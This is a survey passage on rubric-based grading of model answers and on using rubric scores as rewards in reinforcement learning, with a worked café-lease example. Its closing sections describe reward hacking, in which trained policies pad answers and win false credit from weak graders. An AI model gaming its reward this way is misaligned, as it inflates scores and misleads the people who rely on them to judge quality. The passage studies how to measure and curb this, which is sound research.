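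The strict rule suits a list where every item is indispensable, but it is very sensitive to grading errors, since a single wrong "no" fails a perfect draft. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that if ten checks each wrongly and independently fail 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% of correct outputs (0.95¹⁰) pass. At the same error rate, a perfect draft would pass the café's five criteria 77% of the time. Under the rule that counts avoided faults as earned, the same errors would lower its average score only to 0.95.

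Asgari and colleagues measured the effect on security reports in which they had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. With a rubric written by a language model, the strict rule passed 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one "no" raised this to 69.4% with the same verdicts. The looser rule would also pass a café draft that was perfect except for an invented tax saving, though. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, sets a much lower threshold and gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of 30 criteria.

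A formula can also be learned from past examples. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that learns decision trees to turn a set of yes/no verdicts into a judgment. The trees can represent combinations that a sum can't, such as giving a recommendation little credit unless the price difference is right. The method needs a fixed checklist and a supply of earlier judgments, so it doesn't work for a rubric written for a single café.

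### One rating for the whole draft

A holistic grader reads the entire rubric and gives one overall rating, so it can account for faults that no single criterion covers, such as a recommendation that contradicts the cost figures. Training systems can use either this rating or the sum of the verdicts on the individual criteria as the reward.

Asgari and colleagues compared the two approaches on texts that human annotators had checked for unsupported claims. Their ten checks, applied as a checklist under the strict rule, passed 41% of the texts that the annotators considered faithful to their sources. When the grader read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75%. Much of the difference came from question answering. A good answer there has to draw modest conclusions from several passages, but one check prohibited conclusions beyond what the source directly supports.

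This counts against the strict rule more than against checklists, since a weighted sum would also have let a good answer pass despite one borderline inference. On the security reports, the choice between a checklist and a paragraph hardly mattered. Six checks written by hand passed 96% of correct reports as a checklist and 98% as a paragraph, while twelve written by a model passed 4% in either form. The model's checks included requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

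Overall ratings without specific criteria depend much more on the grader than checklist verdicts do. Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models rate the security reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and counted only a 5 as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. With the handwritten checklist, all three passed at least 95% of them. When the graders had no criteria at all, Sonnet passed every report that was missing a finding, because its instructions didn't tell it to check for completeness.

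### Whether checklists bring grades closer to human judgment

*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) introduced TICK, a method in which a language model writes a yes/no checklist for each instruction and then grades answers with it. Exact agreement with human preferences rose from 46.4%, when the model scored answers directly, to 52.2% with the checklist, so nearly half of the judgments still didn't match. The paper also uses the checklists for revision, under the name STICK.

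*CheckEval* tests a more elaborate procedure on news summaries and chatbot replies. People divide a quality such as fluency into narrower parts and write a question for each, and a language model adds variations and removes poor questions. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". In one example, human raters gave a chatbot reply the highest mark for naturalness. The reply got 2 out of 5 from a grader using an ordinary scale and 7 out of 8 on the checklist, where the one "no" was for a sentence that strayed from the topic.

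The biggest improvement was in agreement among the 12 grading models. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the average for summaries rose from 0.09 with the ordinary scale to 0.48, and the average for chatbot replies rose from 0.06 to 0.45. On a second measure, agreement on the replies rose less, from 0.34 to 0.45. Correlation with human ratings improved less evenly. For summaries, GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. For chatbot replies, Mistral Small fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

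Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human verdicts made grading models agree more with each other but not with people. In *CheckEval*, correlation with people also rose for most of the graders, but its strongest results are for consistency.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) asked whether a grader needs a checklist every time. They had each of eight models judge every case ten times without a checklist, then used one only where the ten judgments were inconsistent. They tried six ways of generating the checklists, including TICK's instructions without the original examples, for a total of 48 combinations of grader and method.

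Selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations when the task was to choose the better of two answers, but no significant improvement when the task was to rate one answer from 1 to 5. No method of writing checklists was best throughout, but having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight models when choosing between two answers.

The team also removed checklist items one at a time to see which removals brought a small model's ratings closer to people's. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the items did some harm, though usually very little. Yet people who read a sample of the harmful items found more than 85% of them usable, and most of those overlapped with human-written criteria. The human ratings may be part of the problem, since the experts who rated the single answers agreed only moderately with one another.

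The studies also use their checklists differently. *CheckEval* calculates the score directly from the answers. Furuhashi and colleagues had the grader answer the questions and then give an overall judgment, so it could answer every question correctly and still give an odd rating. Their result is weak evidence about a rubric like the café's, where a formula adds up the verdicts.

### HealthBench and its physicians

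HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, offers the largest comparison of this kind. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In the subset that *Does the Citation Matter?* uses, about 70% of the criteria describe content an answer should include and 30% content it should avoid.

HealthBench's developers chose GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared it with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only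 about 0.44. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the measurement on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

The model's score of 0.709 is better than it looks, because the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% was specific to the individual case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

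Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement between graders by about 2.5. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Some disagreement might disappear if the graders had more information about the patient, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

The comparison covers only the 34 shared criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria in the AI Overviews study applied to only one conversation each. A specific criterion like C1 could well be easier to grade than a general one about whether an answer hedges appropriately, but we can't tell from the physicians' verdicts.

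### Accuracy and bias in current graders

In the newest measurements, good graders agree with people around 90% of the time on narrow criteria. For *ShellBench*, annotators regraded a sample of the items GPT-6.1 Sol had graded, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with the model on 250 of the 278 where they had reached a consensus. A much smaller model can do as well on some material. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B matched human verdicts on 89.3% of 664 criteria.

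The figure is lower for harder criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's 2026 comparison found that recent low-cost models matched the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of its HealthBench sample. Having the models reason longer changed their overall accuracy across nine datasets by at most half a percentage point and raised the cost by 25% to 108%.

Examples seem more useful, at least for some graders. In the *Autorubric* tests, five graded examples raised Gemini 3 Flash from 78.0% to 80.7% on student chemistry answers, though an older and much smaller model trained specifically on such answers had already reached 86.8%. Huynh and colleagues also found that examples and added context brought GPT-4o closer to human essay graders.

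Graders also tend to err in one direction, either too harsh or too lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch's recent graders were generally harsher than people on rating scales. In a set of essays by language learners, people gave one of the top two levels out of five 36% of the time, while none of the three language models did so more than about 4% of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports even stricter grading. When human experts considered a criterion met, the grading models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. By contrast, the grader in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, was slightly too lenient.

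A developer who compares two models with the same harsh grader may still rank them correctly, since both lose points. The direction of the errors matters more for revision. In the *ShellBench* sample, annotators confirmed 186 of the grader's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so one "not met" in five was wrong. On safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails. A writer who receives a list of failed criteria sees all of the wrong fails without the correct passes. If a grader wrongly failed Draft A on C3, the writer would add a second sentence about upkeep and might exceed 200 words.

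## Using rubric scores as the reward in training

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) usually receives the grader's verdicts only as a combined score, whereas a reviser can read the verdicts themselves. Researchers who train with rubrics mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm developed in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It compares the scores of several answers to the same request, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a good score.

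### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four drafts for the café owner. Three are Drafts A, B and C, and Draft D meets every criterion and makes no tax claim. If an avoided fault counts as points earned, they score 9, 15, 9 and 18 out of 18. The mean is 12.75 and the standard deviation is 3.90. GRPO gives each draft an advantage, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

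advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Draft | Points | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −3.75 | −0.96 |
| B | 15 | +2.25 | +0.58 |
| C | 9 | −3.75 | −0.96 |
| D | 18 | +5.25 | +1.35 |

The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Drafts B and D more likely and those in Drafts A and C less likely. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, write out the quantity that GRPO maximises. For each token it is

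min(r × advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × drift

averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the draft. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a token in Draft D more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, which limits how much the policy learns from one group. "Drift" measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

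Every token in drafts A and C gets the same push of −0.96, so training discourages draft A's correct line about upkeep as much as its invented tax saving. The policy can still learn to mention upkeep, because drafts that mention it will tend to score higher over many groups, but a single group may push the policy the wrong way on a particular sentence.

An appendix to *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, shows how much each criterion contributes. Let the pass rate be the share of the group that meets a criterion, and count a verdict as 1 or 0. A draft's difference from the mean is then the sum, over all criteria, of

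weight × (verdict − pass rate)

Draft A is the only one of the four drafts that omits the price difference, so C1 contributes 5 × (0 − 0.75) = −3.75 points to its total. It is one of two drafts that mention upkeep, so C3 contributes 3 × (1 − 0.5) = +1.5. The recommendation adds 1, the word limit adds 0.5 and the tax claim subtracts 3, for a total of −3.75.

If every draft in a group meets a criterion, the pass rate is 1 and the criterion contributes zero to each draft's advantage, whatever its weight. The same happens if no draft meets it. In either case, the criterion has no effect on the policy update from that group. For example, adding a 3-point criterion that all four café drafts meet would change the scores to 12, 18, 12 and 21 out of 21, but the advantages would stay the same.

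The two rules for penalising faults also give identical advantages, because they differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Choosing between them can reverse a benchmark's ranking, but it makes no difference here unless raising negative scores to zero creates new ties. The strict rule does change the advantages, because only Draft D passes it. Drafts A, B and C would all get an advantage of −0.58, so training would discourage the nearly perfect Draft B as much as the other two. If no draft passed, all four would tie and GRPO would set every advantage to zero.

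### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. They collected about 20,000 questions with reference answers in each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, using each question and its reference answer. The prompt asked for 7 to 20 self-contained items per rubric, and the average was 7.5.

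Each rubric item belongs to one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The seven-item rubric classes both the formula and the lower dose as essential, and the reason for giving only part of the full amount as important.

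Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them. In the summed version, the grader marked each rubric item yes or no, and a formula added the weights of the items marked yes: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the holistic version, the grader read the answer with the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

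The holistic version did best overall. Compared with a policy trained on 1–10 ratings without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its lead was small when the grader without a rubric could compare each answer with the reference answer.

GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect the policy adapting to its grader. Such adaptation can't explain the GPQA result, because multiple-choice questions have known answers. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* reports similar transfer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks that did not come from those documents.

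The holistic reward's success is a little surprising, because with only ten possible ratings for 16 answers, some must tie. A weighted sum can take many more values, but finer distinctions between answers are evidently not enough to make a better reward. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights can be brittle, though they are easier to interpret.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy with the same four criteria for every question: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the policies trained with question-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the generic list missing what each question required and where answers usually failed.

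The shopping-assistant experiment in *QUBRIC* supports the same conclusion but suggests keeping some general criteria. A policy trained only on automatically checkable rewards scored 55.1 for helpfulness. General rubrics raised this to 58.7, and request-specific rubrics raised it to 67.6. Using both gave 67.8, no real improvement. But the request-specific rubrics alone led the policy to repeat recommendations and invent product IDs, and adding the general ones largely stopped this.

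**Reference answers.** In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards below are holistic ratings.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
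| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. The physicians' criteria did no better than a model's when the model had a good answer to work from. Access to that answer mattered more than who wrote the rubric. Without a good answer to work from, six models of different sizes and abilities wrote rubrics that led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

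Training with the full rubric led to a score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%, so the less important items were useful. Removing the category labels, which showed the grader how much each item mattered, raised the score to 38.8%. That difference may be noise, but the experiment gives no sign that weighting the items helped.

Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. The instructions may also have contributed. They were to write pitfalls beginning with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a "Does not mention" pitfall often just restates a required item in the negative. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, which another item already covers. A criterion like the café's C5, which names something the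 model actually invented, might have been more useful.

### Checklist feedback and preference pairs

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback is an alternative to GRPO for training with a rubric. The scores determine which of two answers is better, and the policy learns from these preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built checklists for 130,000 instructions taken from real conversations with chatbots.

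For each instruction, four models of different sizes wrote answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used the instruction and the answers to list ways an answer could fail, then turned these into yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. For a request to make a sentence with "dense", one question was whether the text contained the word (weight 100), and another was whether the sentence was coherent and grammatical (weight 75). The team also added a general requirement to every list that the answer stay on topic and suit the context, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

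The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the system averaged the scores. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the system averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's score. Each answer's total score was a weighted average of its item scores.

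The system kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. It labelled the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one and doesn't require the policy to write new answers during training. The label records which answer scored higher, but not by how much.

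The filter would keep café drafts A and C as a pair because they differ on all five criteria. But their totals are equal, so tiny fluctuations in the grader's scores would decide which draft the policy learned to prefer.

To compare checklists with other sources of preferences, the team repeated the training with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which are trained on preference data to give an answer a single score. The team also tried the same 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist.

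| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Grader without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Grader and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model satisfies detailed instructions, and the FollowBench figure counts only answers that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to more ordinary requests over another model's. A fifth benchmark, IFEval, checks format constraints. Checklists raised the IFEval average from 77.3 to 78.6, while the other methods lowered it.

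Checklists were the only source of feedback that helped on all five benchmarks. The title's claim is still too broad, since the Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem most useful when a request has many requirements that an overall score might not reflect. In a later version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues also improved two other models with the method, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

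The reward models picked the preferred answer more often than checklists did on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments. On its harder chat questions, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and checklists 80.7%. So a grader that agrees more often with people's preferences doesn't necessarily provide better feedback for training. Checklists also worked better in training when they were written after seeing candidate answers, leading to a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for those written from the instruction alone.

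Grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Reducing the number of scores per item from 25 to 5 cut the time by more than half with little loss on InFoBench and IFEval, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Giving more weight to criteria that separate answers

Much of a typical rubric can't contribute to GRPO at a given moment. Before any training, Tyagi and colleagues had two models answer 1,300 prompts several times each and graded every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every answer to a prompt, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Criteria with high weights were just as likely to get the same grade on every answer. If no answer meets a criterion, it has no effect on training until the policy meets it by chance, even if it is essential to the user.

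One response is to weight criteria by how much the verdicts differ within the group. *RuACT* (2026) includes a simple version for comparison, with the formula

new weight = old weight × (1 + 2p(1 − p))

where p is the pass rate. The multiplier is 1 when the verdicts are unanimous and reaches 1.5 when half the answers pass. In the café group, C3 has a pass rate of 0.5, so its weight rises from 3 to 4.5. The other four criteria have pass rates of 0.75 and a multiplier of 1.375. Draft A's score rises from 0.500 to 0.507, and Draft C's falls to 0.493. The tie is broken, but only because the drafts happened to split evenly on upkeep. That has nothing to do with which draft would help the owner more.

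Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, is more cautious. It calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion and compares it with the average for that criterion's category, such as truthfulness or style. It turns the result into a multiplier between 0.67 and 1.5, which changes gradually during training. Each category keeps a fixed share of the reward, and the evaluation still uses the original human weights.

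They trained three models on questions about images and three on HealthBench. The table shows test scores for one model from each set.

| Reward used in training | Image questions, Qwen3-VL-4B | HealthBench, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.6 | 28.0 |
| Everything must pass | 42.8 | 27.8 |
| Weighted sum | 47.1 | 29.6 |
| Weighted sum with equal categories | 47.9 | 30.5 |
| POW3R | 48.8 | 32.7 |

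The all-or-nothing reward barely changed either model, probably because so few answers passed that in most groups every answer scored zero. POW3R had the highest average score for all six models, ahead of the ordinary weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Some of that lead came from giving the categories equal shares, which needs no information about the policy.

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps than the slower of the two alternatives. Against the faster one, the speed-up ranges from 2 to 3.5 times. On the image questions, POW3R first reached 46 points at step 83, compared with step 249 for the weighted sum and step 332 for the version with equal categories. All the recorded steps are multiples of 83, so the ratios are rough.

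Tyagi and colleagues show that moving weight away from unanimous criteria widens the gaps between rewards. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change that widens all the gaps by the same factor, so these gains must come from changing the balance among the criteria on which answers differ, or from breaking ties.

There is no obvious best way to weight the criteria. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to those with lower pass rates, on the reasoning that the policy still has more to learn there. POW3R favours those with pass rates near 50%. It treats a criterion that a quarter of answers meet the same as one that three quarters meet, because their scores have the same spread.

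### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of standardised tests, where some questions are harder than others and some are better at telling strong candidates from weak ones. For an answer of quality z, the chance of meeting a criterion is

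P(met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a measures how sharply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts a and b from the request and the criterion's wording, and training updates it with new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, assuming extreme values are unlikely.

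Two answers with equal points can now receive different rewards. Even a unanimous criterion can affect the gaps between answers, because the reward is no longer a sum. This matters because 52% to 81% of criteria were unanimous within groups in the team's tests.

But the formula doesn't use the author's points. If all five café criteria had the same difficulty and discrimination, Draft A would beat Draft C by three verdicts to two, even though the author considered the missing price difference the most important item. The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. C4 could break this assumption, since a fuller answer is more likely to exceed 200 words. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics whose criteria all reflect the same quality.

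They compared the methods on two scientific datasets, one medical and one general, using Qwen3.5-4B. The average score, weighted by the rubric's own points, was 70.0 before training, 73.8 with ordinary GRPO, 74.7 with POW3R and 75.5 with Rubric Response Theory. Rubric Response Theory scored highest even on the measure that ordinary GRPO used as its reward, and its gains were largest on criteria that the untrained model often missed. On the medical and scientific datasets, it scored highest on every group of criteria of medium or greater difficulty, usually by about 3 to 6 points.

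Each condition had only one training run, and two other models showed no clear benefit. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the average share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. POW3R's lead over ordinary GRPO was also smaller here (0.9 points) than in its developers' experiments.

The stronger reason to use the method may be that it saves time, since grading took longer than any other part of a training step. The system can estimate which ungraded criterion would be most informative about the current answers, grade that one, update its estimates and choose again. With half the criteria chosen this way, it scored 73.9, about the same as ordinary GRPO with all of them. Ordinary GRPO with a random half scored 71.4. On the medical dataset and one of the scientific ones, grading half the criteria this way shortened each training step by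 24% to 29%.

### Rewriting the question along with the rubric

Reweighting criteria can't help when all responses get the same result on each one, and the request itself may be the cause. *QUBRIC* starts from the observation that a broad request has too many good answers for a list of specific criteria to cover. One remedy is to have a model narrow the request, but this can go wrong.

In one case, a user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote this as a question about the normal upper limit according to a particular 2018 guideline. The rubric required a specific figure and explicit attribution to the guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have had no differences in reward to learn from.

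*QUBRIC* extracts key points from the answers of several stronger models, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. The new version of the testosterone question describes a sports doctor reviewing an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. One criterion is whether the answer includes ruling out natural causes. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished among the four answers. *QUBRIC* also tests each question and its rubric on the untrained policy and keeps only the pairs with a pass rate between 20% and 50%.

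The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on 8,000 such questions, giving general criteria 30% of the reward and question-specific ones 70%. It then changed one part of the process at a time. The scores below are for the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard.

| Training data | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 71.0 |
| Original questions with rubrics | 68.6 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
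| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| Full method without the pass-rate filter | 69.7 |
| Full method with rubrics written from the stronger model's answer alone | 71.1 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Training on the original questions made the model slightly worse, so adding a rubric to an existing set of requests doesn't always help. The filter added almost 7 points. Comparing the stronger model's answer with the policy's own when writing the criteria added more than 5, probably because it focused the criteria on the policy's mistakes.

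The full method also raised the average on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning from 56.4 to 62.7, although each result comes from a single run. Strict compliance with format instructions on IFEval fell from 84.0 to 82.3. Another risk of rewriting is that the policy trains on carefully constructed scenarios, and this training may not carry over to the short, vague questions people often ask. The gain on Arena-Hard, which is based on real users' requests, suggests that it does.

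## When training raises the rubric score but not the quality

A policy can learn to raise its rubric score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose it produces a new version of Draft B, the café answer that met every criterion except C3. The new version mentions upkeep, but it also adds three paragraphs on trends in the coffee trade and runs to 500 words. It gains 3 points for C3 and loses 2 for C4, so its score rises from 15 to 16 out of 18. Training would then make such padding more likely. A grading mistake can have the same effect. If the grader took "all-in" to mean that the lease includes upkeep, a draft would earn 3 points for something it never stated.

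The padded draft scores higher because the rubric gives too little weight to brevity, and the "all-in" draft scores higher because the grader was careless. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### One grader for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection by Li and colleagues. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the model that graded the answers. The weak grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

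The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training, so any difference between its scores and the training scores came from the graders. To check the rubrics themselves, the three models also compared answers without seeing a rubric.

The panel was not necessarily right when it disagreed with the strong training grader. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and scientific experts, the panel's members had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, and the training grader scored 0.80.

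### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the team graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each field. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

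If the grader newly credits C1 (5 points) and C3 (3 points), and all three panel models reject C3, the rate is 3/8, or 38%.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Random grading errors also produce false new credits, so the rate can be high even if the policy hasn't learned to fool the grader. These false credits make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements become rarer. They could account for much of the steady 15% to 21% under the strong grader.

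The HealthBench results show harm more clearly. When trained with the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, although its training score kept rising. When trained with the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak grader still improved the policy overall, but continuing past step 200 undid about a fifth of the gain. Exploitation also rose by about 25 percentage points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't confined to a small model.

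To find out how the graders went wrong, the team had one language model describe each of 53,447 false credits and another sort the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size.

| Error | Share | Case from the study | How it could happen with the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36% | The criterion required at least three items, each explained, and the grader accepted several examples without checking this | The criterion asks for the price difference and the sum behind it, and the draft gives only the difference |
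| Implied content credited as stated | 35% | The grader accepted a claim that a reader could infer but the answer never made | The draft calls the lease "all-in" and gets credit for mentioning upkeep |
| Loose topical matching | 29% | The grader accepted a related concept in place of the one required | The draft says leasing "costs more in the long run" and gets credit for the €2,400 |

The grading instructions already told the grader to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, but this was not enough. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in rubric grading. The shared rubrics may also be responsible, since a list with many compound criteria gives every grader many chances to make the first error. Splitting those criteria might help, but the study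 didn't test it.

### What the rubric leaves out

A strong grader can't enforce a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain. The panel compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the final medical policy trained with the strong grader. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

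The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more, but with more padding and more mistakes.

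The judges without a rubric weren't entirely neutral about length, because they were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it probably contributed to the 78.4%. No doctors made the same comparison. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

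Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance between presence criteria, which are met when the answer contains something, and absence criteria, which are met when it lacks an error or fault. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In the café rubric, the absence criteria (the word limit and the invented tax saving) account for 6 of 18 points, or 33%.

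The imbalance arises because a rubric author can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. A policy can then gain points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and loses little if some of them are wrong. During training, the satisfaction rate for presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

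The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The team followed each question through training and compared the answers at different stages. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the answers may have contained more errors only because they made more claims.

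All these quantities changed together in a single training run. Showing that the imbalance was responsible would require training comparable policies with more weight on absence criteria and checking whether their answers stay short and accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this, but they recommend it as a next step.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader is the best-supported remedy for false credit. It kept exploitation low in both medicine and science and prevented most of the late decline on HealthBench. Judges working without a rubric also saw a smaller fall in overall quality, 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, though they still preferred the original models. A stronger grader costs more to run because it has to read every answer the policy writes during training.

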